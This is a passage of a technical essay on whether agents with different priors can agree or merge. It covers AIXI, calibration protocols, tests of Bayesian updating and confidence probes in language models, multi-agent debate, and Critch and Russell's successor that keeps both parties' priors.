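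For an agent that acts, even unlimited experience may not make the starting prior irrelevant. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. They show how to build a universal prior that locks AIXI into any habit a program can describe, such as never leaving a room. The prior gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally as long as the agent keeps the habit, but that the agent will never receive any reward again once it breaks the habit.

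Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the punishing hypothesis has ten times the weight of all the others combined. Breaking the habit then has an expected reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If staying in the room has an expected reward above 0.1, the agent stays. While it stays, both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, so the odds remain at ten to one forever.

An agent with an ordinary universal prior would soon open the door. Sharing its experience would not persuade the other agent to leave, because the punishing hypothesis makes the normal predictions about everything that agent observes while it stays inside, including other agents walking out unharmed. The hypothesis differs only in predicting that this agent will be punished if it walks out. The two agents could therefore make the same predictions about everything they were going to see and still disagree about what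 to do.

Leike and Hutter attribute such priors to "unlucky or adversarial" choices of machine, and a programmer who picked an ordinary language would be unlikely to get one by accident. But they note that nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. The usual measure of an agent's success doesn't help, because it averages rewards over all computable environments, using weights from a universal prior. AIXI can score close to the minimum when those weights come from a different universal prior than its own. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that keeps a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

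The agent could escape by exploring more than its prior justifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a time as if it were true. The trapped agent would eventually pick an ordinary hypothesis, leave the room and see what happens. But leaving is a terrible gamble under its prior, so the agent would have to act against that prior before it has any evidence that the prior is wrong.

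### Agreement by conversation without a common prior

Aaronson's limit on how many messages two agents need to reach approximate agreement assumes that they share a prior. Nayebi (2025) drops that assumption in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* and allows any number of agents and tasks. Each task has D possible states and a quantity between 0 and 1 for the agents to estimate. The agents use their own priors, know each other's information partitions and exchange honest messages. They succeed if their estimates come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ.

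For two agents and one task, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the number of messages that grows in proportion to

D + 1/(ε²δ²).

The first term covers reaching a common prior, and the second covers reaching agreement once the agents have one. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about a billion, whereas the second term is 10,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1. Nayebi concludes that agreement on complex tasks may be impractical even between ideal agents.

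To get the first term, he has the agents talk until their partitions are fine enough for any beliefs to fit a common prior, a condition Hellman and Samet call tightness. The agents then adopt that prior and continue as Aaronson's would. The argument assumes that as long as two agents disagree, one of them will soon learn something new from their messages. This is true with a common prior but can fail without one. In the nine-state exchange where one agent gives state 3 double weight, for example, the agents end still at 1/3 and 1/2. A common prior can fit their beliefs across the nine states, but only if it gives zero probability to the three states they still consider possible.

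Nayebi's limit is therefore best read as applying to agents that keep learning until their evidence settles the matter, or that are willing to replace their priors. It leaves open whether rationality requires agents to replace their priors, which is the question they started with.

He also proves that, for some problems, any method of reaching agreement requires a number of bits that grows with the number of tasks, the square of the number of agents and the logarithm of 1/ε. In his proof, each agent holds a number and they all need to estimate the total, so each doubling of the precision requires about one more bit per pair of agents. The proof assumes a common prior, so it doesn't show that different priors increase the amount of communication needed.

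For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper limit becomes exponential in D. In his example, two agents share a prior, accept loose agreement and face a task with only one possible state, and the formula gives a number of steps with more than 26 billion digits. Two agents who know that only one state is possible cannot disagree about it, so the size of the figure reflects how loose the limit is rather than how hard agreement would be. He acknowledges that models trained mostly on human writing may have priors close to those of people, which would make agreement easier.

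### Agreement through calibrated forecasts

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth look for methods of reaching agreement that real computers can run. They replace the common prior with a calibration condition on the agents' forecasts, so the agents do not have to share a prior or even have one. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. The agents take turns announcing and revising forecasts of the same outcome, and they come to agree on the forecast. In one version, an agent announces only which action it would take.

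Calibration can force agreement. Suppose an AI and a doctor exchange forecasts over many days about whether patients are ill, and on 100 of those days they finish with the AI at 0.6 and the doctor at 0.4. At most one of those forecasts can match the fraction of the 100 patients who turned out to be ill. If each forecaster must be calibrated even within groups sorted by what the other said, they therefore cannot finish far apart on many days. Both forecasts must match the same recorded frequency, just as both posteriors in Aumann's proof must equal the same prior probability.

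Calibration suits agents that make thousands of similar predictions and soon learn the results. It is much less useful for a question that comes up only once, because there is no frequency to match. It is also a weaker standard than it sounds, since a forecaster that gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on half the days, even if the forecaster could have known which days.

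Following Bayes' rule does not ensure calibration either. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* notes that the statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that Bayesians with correct priors are calibrated. An agent with an incorrect prior also expects to be calibrated, but its record may show that it isn't. If it corrects its forecasts to fit the record, it may come to agree with the other agent on the kind of question the record covers, while keeping a different prior for everything else.

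## What AI agents can learn about each other's priors

The prior in Dai's example is easy to read because the AI's probability for heads is a single number in its code. Language models, which most current AI agents run on, contain no such number. A language model consists of billions of numerical weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. For any passage, the weights determine the probability of each possible next word. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore find out how the model would respond to any evidence that can be expressed in words.

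In one sense, this gives the model a prior. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives a probability for every possible text, and the model's predictions follow from these by conditioning. But they are probabilities of texts, not of the events the texts describe. A text that mentions rain and then wet streets is different from one that mentions wet streets and then rain, and the multiplication does not ensure that the model's probabilities for the two fit together as Bayes' rule requires. If they don't, no single prior over events is consistent with the model's answers.

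### Whether language models update by Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. In one example, a text ends by naming the speaker's favourite author. The researchers measured the odds a model gave to Jane Austen over William Shakespeare with and without the earlier sentence "I prefer reading social observers". Separately, they measured how probable the model made that sentence if the speaker's favourite was Austen and if it was Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, adding the sentence should multiply the odds by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

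They made 6,460 such comparisons for each model. The table gives results for three of the five model families. A slope of 1 would mean that the updates, measured on a logarithmic scale, were the right size on average.

| Model family | Weights (billions) | Correlation between expected and actual updates | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
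| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models did better, but all of them updated too little. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply a model's odds by 10, by the model's own figures, typically multiplies them by about 3. Suppose such a model starts with even odds between two authors and ends at 3 to 1 after seeing this evidence. Two agents could both read its weights correctly and still infer different priors. An agent that asked for the model's odds before the evidence would conclude that its prior was 1 to 1, while an agent that saw only the final odds and divided them by 10 would get 3 to 10.

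The probability of a string of words is an imperfect measure of confidence in the claim it expresses. Imran and colleagues suspect that the updates look small partly because their evidence sentences were much less probable than the names. They also warn against extrapolating to larger models or to models with further training, which include nearly all those now in use.

Researchers can instead ask a model to state its probabilities. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude. Their stated posteriors were close to those Bayes' rule gives from their stated priors and likelihoods, though the differences were statistically significant. But in one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses.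 Such evidence makes the other hypothesis certain whatever its prior, as long as that prior was above zero, so a correct update reveals almost nothing about the prior.

### Forecasts that drift without new data

Another test does not require likelihoods. A Bayesian agent cannot expect its probability for an event to rise on average, because that expectation would already be a reason to raise it. After two heads in four tosses, Omar, who started with a strong expectation of heads, gives heads a probability of 11/14. He will move to 12/15 if the next toss lands heads and to 11/15 if it lands tails. Weighting these by his current probabilities of heads and tails, 11/14 and 3/14, gives 11/14 again. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

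According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate the property in controlled experiments with artificial data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) explains that the test compares a model's predictions for the next item in a series and for a much later item, given the same history. For example, if a model is inventing survey respondents one at a time, its prediction for the 200th should match its prediction for the 20th until it has invented some of those in between.

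The model generates the later data from its own probabilities, so a bad prior cannot explain a predictable drift in them. When the data come from elsewhere, a bad prior can cause such a drift even in an agent that follows Bayes' rule perfectly, as Omar does. Anyone who knew that his coin was fair could predict that his probability of heads would fall from 0.90 towards 0.50.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift on realistic questions. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on questions from forecasting sites, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and assigned a probability to the view expressed at each step. The score is the slope of the line that best fits the change in this probability against its starting value. With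 a score of 0.1, if a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, a step of reasoning moves the two probabilities 0.05 further apart on average.

For models reasoning alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. Scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference. An ideal Bayesian would not change its mind by thinking, since thinking brings no new evidence. A reasoner with limited computing power may have to change its mind this way, but if it can foresee the direction of the change, it should already have adjusted its belief.

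A judge estimated these probabilities from the text, not from the models' internals. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated about 20 questions. Random errors by the judge do not easily explain the positive scores. Such errors would tend to make the scores negative, because if the judge overestimates a starting probability, it will seem to fall later. The developers have since released successors to all six models.

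He and colleagues cite a more favourable result from Gupta and colleagues, who found that models given enough coin tosses in their prompt updated much as Bayes' rule requires, despite starting from a biased prior. A current model may therefore have something close to a prior for the bias of a coin. But He and colleagues also cite findings that a model's answers can depend on the order in which its prompt lists examples, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in any order. On questions that take paragraphs to describe, two copies of a model with the same weights and evidence could therefore disagree because they read the facts in a different order.

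### Reading beliefs from inside a model

Reading an agent's current beliefs, (a) on the earlier list, is harder than it seemed when the agent is a language model, because the probabilities these models state often differ from what researchers find inside them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked how confident they are, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It attributes this to the models failing to express an internal signal that does exist.

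Researchers usually look for such signals with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would turn out right. Their main subject, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was overconfident. Its forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for its stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. In two general-purpose models, probes reduced the gap from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

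A smaller gap does not show that the probe has found what the model believes. The probe was trained on thousands of questions with known outcomes. On Eternis-Forecaster, it was no better than the model's own statements at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, so it may mainly have learned how far to discount the model's confidence. An observer who had studied the model's record could do the same without access to its activations. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe separated right from wrong forecasts better than the model's statements did, which suggests that the activations held information missing from those statements.

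*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used probes to predict two measures of confidence rather than correctness. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure. The paper concludes that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that a model computes its confidence around the time it answers, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked. The stored value reflects more than the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Aumann's theorem applies to posteriors, and it is not obvious which of at least three numbers an agent inspecting such a model should treat as its posterior: the stated probability, the probability of the words, or the output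 of a probe.

To learn about another agent's prior, an agent also needs to know how the other would respond to different evidence. Eternis-Forecaster's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to this. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the model's prompts and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of these cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally varies. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107. When they inserted a misleading article, the model usually treated it as true and cited it openly.

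The weights and the prompt also determined most of the forecast before the model began reasoning. When the researchers made a larger version of the model answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of questions and stated nearly the same confidence as it did after reasoning. Reasoning mostly made the model favour its leading answer more strongly.

Two agents with copies of each other's weights could run the same experiment on each other. Each could remove a piece of evidence from the other's prompt, run the copy and see how far its forecast moved. This would reveal (c), the rule from evidence to belief, for one question in one wording. A complete prior has far too many entries to recover this way, which is also why Nayebi's limit on conversation is so large. The weights determine every entry, but nobody can list the entries by reading the weights, and the tests of updating show that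 they may be inconsistent with each other when someone computes them.

### Whether similar training gives similar priors

AI agents that can't fully read each other's priors might still have reason to expect those priors to be similar, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

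| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

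Some errors would tempt almost any reasoner, so random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often two models agree on wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter one, which uses all the models outside a given pair to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. Only agreement above that rate would suggest that the two models share something the other models lack.

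Forecasts give a more direct comparison of probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, it cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from other research. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the result almost unchanged.

Two agents' forecast errors can be highly correlated even when their priors differ. Suppose one agent gives every event a probability of 0.6 and the other gives every event 0.4. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, their errors always differ by exactly 0.2 and so have a correlation of 1. Yet the agents disagree about every event and would bet against each other on all of them. Agreement on wrong answers is also compatible with different priors, since two models can choose the same wrong option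 while one gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4.

The meaning of this similarity also depends on what counts as evidence. If training text is evidence, two models may agree because they have seen so much of the same data, as Nora and Omar did after 2,000 tosses, even though their priors could have been far apart. If the prior is whatever a trained model brings to a new conversation, similar errors are a sign of similar priors. The second definition suits agents that meet after training and cannot undo it. Open training records would help separate the two kinds of prior and show which remaining differences came from the kind of accidents Hanson's argument is about.

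### Models that exchange answers and reasons

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with taking the most common first answer, using five copies of a model and seven sets of questions on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. The table gives average accuracy when every copy sees all the others' answers.

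| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate beat a single copy in three of these four comparisons but never beat the vote. The average accuracy of the individual copies, measured before any voting, stayed almost the same from round to round, so about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

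The researchers explain this by modeling each copy's belief as a set of counts, like the imaginary tosses in Nora's and Omar's priors. Suppose a copy has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 3/5. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds them to its counts. If each answer has a 3/5 chance of being right, it can expect three right and two wrong, which brings the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 3/5. The probability may fall to 4/10 in a debate where only one answer is right, or rise to 8/10 in one where all five are, but on average the exchange doesn't improve it.

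The agents Aumann and Aaronson described learn from each other because each has seen something the other hasn't. Copies of one model debating the same question, by contrast, have the same weights and the same evidence, and their answers differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. A copy that treats another's answer as new evidence is mostly counting its own opinion again. Because the copies have the same weights, these debates also don't test whether agents with different priors converge.

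Sharing reasons could still help. If one copy points out a mistake in a calculation, the others can check it, so right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones. The model of counts leaves this out, but the flat accuracy suggests that it happened rarely or that persuasive mistakes cancelled it out. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) notes that Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat voting under other assumptions. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate reached 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote. On school mathematics, a team with different roles reached only 80.3% after debating, compared with 93.7% for its vote. With a single role and a model of 32 billion weights, debate and voting were nearly equal on similar problems.

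In one variant of the debate, each copy had a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer without considering any reasons. After five rounds, accuracy was about five percentage points higher than in ordinary debate, though still below the simple vote. Choi and colleagues mention earlier research in which debating models often settled on the majority view even when it was a common misconception.

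When He and colleagues had two copies of a model argue opposite sides, the predictable drift in forecasts was no longer statistically significant for any of the six models. For paper decisions, all 18 scores were still positive. Arguing both sides may therefore reduce a model's tendency to entrench its first opinion on some subjects but not others.

Using different models does not guarantee independent opinions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes could not identify which one. Agents that treated their agreement as evidence of truth would have been most misled on the questions where they shared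 a mistake.

### Agents that have to predict each other

Events that depend on what the agents do, unlike rain, would pose a further difficulty even with better probes and more consistent models. Ann and Bob, who were trying to meet, each need a prior over how the other chooses where to go. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, Ann's program runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and neither ever finishes.

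In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game will learn to predict one another if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually follow. They will also come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. As with the merging of opinions, their priors may differ as long as they don't exclude what happens.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always does better in the current round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until its opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defect forever. Whatever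 probabilities a player gives to the different rounds, its best reply is also a strategy of this kind. The players can therefore have different priors without either ruling out the strategy the other will choose.

That solution works for one known game and a very small set of strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that still contains the best replies to priors over that set. Matching pennies shows why this is hard. Each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match, while player 2 wins otherwise. If both players chose without randomness and each could predict the other, player 1 would always match and player 2 would always avoid matching, which is impossible. Several theorems seemed to rule out any solution with a large set.

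*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) got around them with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output heads or tails, then outputs the one the oracle calls less likely. Any fixed answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the probabilities are exactly equal, so it says "heads" half the time. The program then outputs heads half the time too, which makes the probabilities equal, as the rule requires. Similarly, players in matching pennies can end up choosing at random.

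The 2016 solution mainly concerned players who don't know which game they are in. Wyeth and colleagues, some of whom worked on that solution, write that it did not fully state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their set of strategies contains every strategy a computer can carry out and the best replies to every reasonable prior over the set. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors come close to a Nash equilibrium. In unknown games, players may need to explore more than their priors justify, as the AIXI agent trapped in its room did, so the proof there uses Thompson sampling.

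A computer can approximate some reflective oracles. Its answers approach the correct ones, although it can never determine how close they are. But all the players must use the same oracle, and many reflective oracles exist. These can give different answers about programs that never finish, when nothing else determines the answer. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming that all players share one, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Two AI agents could perhaps choose one program that approximates an oracle and both install it. They could then keep different priors and still learn to predict each other, but only because they had agreed on a starting point without basing that choice on evidence.

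## Whether different priors stop agents from merging

Dai doubts that agents with different priors will merge, and explains why with a story about an alien safe. Two AIs find the safe together. According to a plaque, they may try to open it the next day for one dollar per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Because their priors differ, each assigns a probability of 0.9 to a different combination.

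If the AIs stay apart, each will try its own guess, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. If they instead merge overnight into a new AI whose prior is the average of theirs, the new AI gives each guess a probability of 0.45, because each original AI thinks the other's guess has no chance. The new AI values a try at 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so it tries neither guess. Both AIs can foresee this, so both refuse to merge.

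Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be unable to agree on a rational successor but able to agree on an "irrational" one. He suggested that standard decision theory describes individuals, whereas AIs may have to represent groups. Whether he was right depends on what a successor could do with two priors other than average them.

### Combining goals when beliefs agree

For agents that share their beliefs, Harsanyi had described the successor in 1955, in a theorem unrelated to his lottery over types. It assumes that each member of a group ranks options by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

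U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows geometrically where the weights come from. Each policy the successor might follow is a point on a graph, with party 1's expected utility on the horizontal axis and party 2's on the vertical axis. The successor may also toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, which adds every point on the line between them, so the points fill a convex region. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one party's expected utility without lowering the other's, which puts it on the region's upper right edge. A straight line can touch the region at any point on that edge without entering it, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

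The coin matters in another of Dai's examples, where the AIs differ only in their goals. One wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each assigns a utility of 1 to success and 0 to anything else. A successor that maximizes the sum of these utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If the chances are 0.90 for paperclips and 0.88 for staples, it will make only paperclips, so the staple AI will refuse to merge.

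Dai took this as another case in which a Bayesian successor is unacceptable. But the AIs could weight their utilities in the ratio 88 to 90, which makes the two plans equally good for the successor, and instruct it to toss a coin between them. Their chances of success would then be 0.45 and 0.44. Being indifferent, the successor has no reason of its own to toss the coin, but doing so is consistent with maximising expected utility. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this as a general limitation, since the weights may pick out a whole side of the region and leave the parties to choose a point on it.

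### Why no compromise belief will do

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could form its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, then maximise expected utility as one person would. They also required the group to adopt any belief its members all share and to make Pareto-optimal decisions. They proved that a group can meet all these conditions only if one member dictates its beliefs.

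Mongin (1995) reached similar results using Savage's theory in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. If the group must share every strict preference that all its members hold, then under some technical restrictions it must adopt one member's ranking. If the group must also prefer an option that at least one member strictly prefers and nobody objects to, no rule for combining their preferences works unless the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities, an exception Mongin notes in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*.

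An example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler shows how different beliefs can make merging difficult. Two men are considering a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, calling the duel off 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each is 90% sure that he will win, so each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 and prefers to fight. A group that weights the two men equally gets 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so no belief about the winner could make it favour the duel. It could share their preference only if it gave one man more than five-sixths of the weight and believed that he had more than a five-sixths chance of winning.

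Most people would say that the group should stop the duel. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) argues that people's preferences bind an observer only when taken together with their reasons. He calls unanimity "spurious" when people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons, and holds that it then gives the observer no reason to follow it.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore weaken the condition, requiring the group to respect unanimous indifference only between options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They prove that a group satisfies this exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. Surprisingly, the condition constrains the group's beliefs even though it applies only where the members' beliefs agree. The proof starts from an event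 to which every member gives a probability of 1/2. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen, so the group must be indifferent too and must also give the event a probability of 1/2. The proof then derives the weighted sum from such cases.

Weighted averages also appear when agents have ranges of probabilities instead of single ones. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that if a group respects unanimity whenever its members' tastes agree, each probability in the group's range must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities. If one agent's range is 0.3 to 0.5 and another's is 0.4 to 0.6, the group's range must lie between 0.3 and 0.6.

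Other writers object to averaging even for a group with an impartial observer. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that members can agree on a probability and yet all revise it once they pool their evidence. In Aaronson's example of the person who may be an old man or a young woman, both agents assign a probability of 1/2, though their combined evidence gives the answer. The restricted condition would require the group's preferences to be based on that 1/2. Transparent agents can avoid this by pooling their evidence first.

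Averaged beliefs also depend on whether the averaging comes before or after updating. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a group can both maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule only if it adds its members' utilities and combines their beliefs geometrically, by multiplying weighted powers of their probabilities and rescaling the results. This would not make the merger work, because each guess at the combination has zero probability under one of the priors and therefore a geometric average of zero. If the AIs spread their remaining 10% in the same way over the other combinations, their successor would be certain that both guesses were wrong.

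These standards suit someone who decides on behalf of others, such as a magistrate who can forbid a duel. The two AIs at the safe are deciding for themselves, and each can refuse. They will merge only if each prefers merging by its own beliefs, even though an observer might dismiss their shared wish to try the lock as spurious unanimity. The full Pareto condition is therefore hard to give up for a voluntary merger, because if a successor violates it, there is another deal both parties would prefer. Keeping it means dropping one of Hylland and Zeckhauser's other conditions.

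### A successor that keeps both priors

Critch and Russell give up the requirement that the successor form a single belief separately from its values. The geometric argument doesn't need one. If each party's expected utility is calculated from that party's own beliefs, the points still fill a convex region, and every Pareto-optimal policy still maximises a weighted sum,

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is an expectation under party 1's beliefs and E₂ is one under party 2's.

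Now suppose the successor will observe something before it acts. Each party's expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by the probabilities that party gives them. So the part of the sum that depends on what the successor does after observing o is

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

To carry out the original plan, the successor must maximise this expression after observing o. It judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to o, so the party that predicted better gains influence. If the parties have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and the expression reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

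In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gives a whole cake a utility of 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each starts with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. The table compares the robot's options at that point, with the weights scaled to add up to one.

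| The robot's choice on seeing red | Alice | Bob | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

With shifting weights, Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No fixed weights could give them both 27. A robot that always gave Alice between one-third and two-thirds of the weight would split the cake whatever its colour, and outside that range it would give the whole cake to the same person each time. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, it could either split the cake or give it all to the person with more weight, but the other person would still expect no more than 20.

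The cake's colour matters to the robot only because the parties disagree about it, just as a singer's birth year matters to someone holding the stakes of a bet on it. But a small disagreement may not be worth betting on, because Alice and Bob each value the second half of the cake less than the first. If Alice gave red a probability of 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.4, their weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and an even split would still have a higher weighted sum than giving Alice the whole cake, 20 against 18.

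Under the same rule, the successor opens the safe by trying both combinations, and it gives the contents to whichever AI guessed right. AI 1 believes its own guess will work with probability 0.9, so it expects 2.7. AI 2 has the same confidence in its own guess and also expects 2.7. With equal weights, these sum to 5.4, compared with 4 from keeping both dollars. Each AI expects exactly what it would have expected alone, so it loses nothing at the safe by merging, and it has reason to merge if doing so saves it something elsewhere, such as the expense of enforcing contracts.

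Dai might call this successor irrational, since no single probability for each combination explains why it treats the two AIs as it does. Critch describes it as an ordinary Bayesian with a peculiar belief. It behaves as if someone had tossed a hidden coin. If the coin landed heads, the world works as Alice thinks and her utility is the right one to maximise; if tails, the same goes for Bob. Each observation is then evidence about the coin, and the shifting weights are the successor's posterior for it. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction and that combining facts and values like this looks like a category mistake. But the description shows that Dai's AIs can merge without giving up expected utility, provided they give up the idea that their successor's beliefs and values are separate.

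Outsiders may still doubt that such a deal makes anyone better off. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that a trade based on different tastes is unobjectionable because tastes cannot be wrong, while a trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. They count a deal as an improvement only if some single belief, if everyone held it, would make them all prefer the deal. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would need the probability of red to be above 2/3 and Bob would need it below 1/3. The plan for the safe also fails when the alternative is keeping the dollars, because each guess would need a probability of more than 2/3.

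This matters if the AIs serve someone who is responsible for the result. If one person owns both AIs and expects at most one guess to be right, that owner would see them spend two dollars, worth 4 in total, for contents worth 3. But the AIs would spend the same two dollars if they stayed separate, so forbidding the merger would not save the owner any money.

### What the parties have to know and keep

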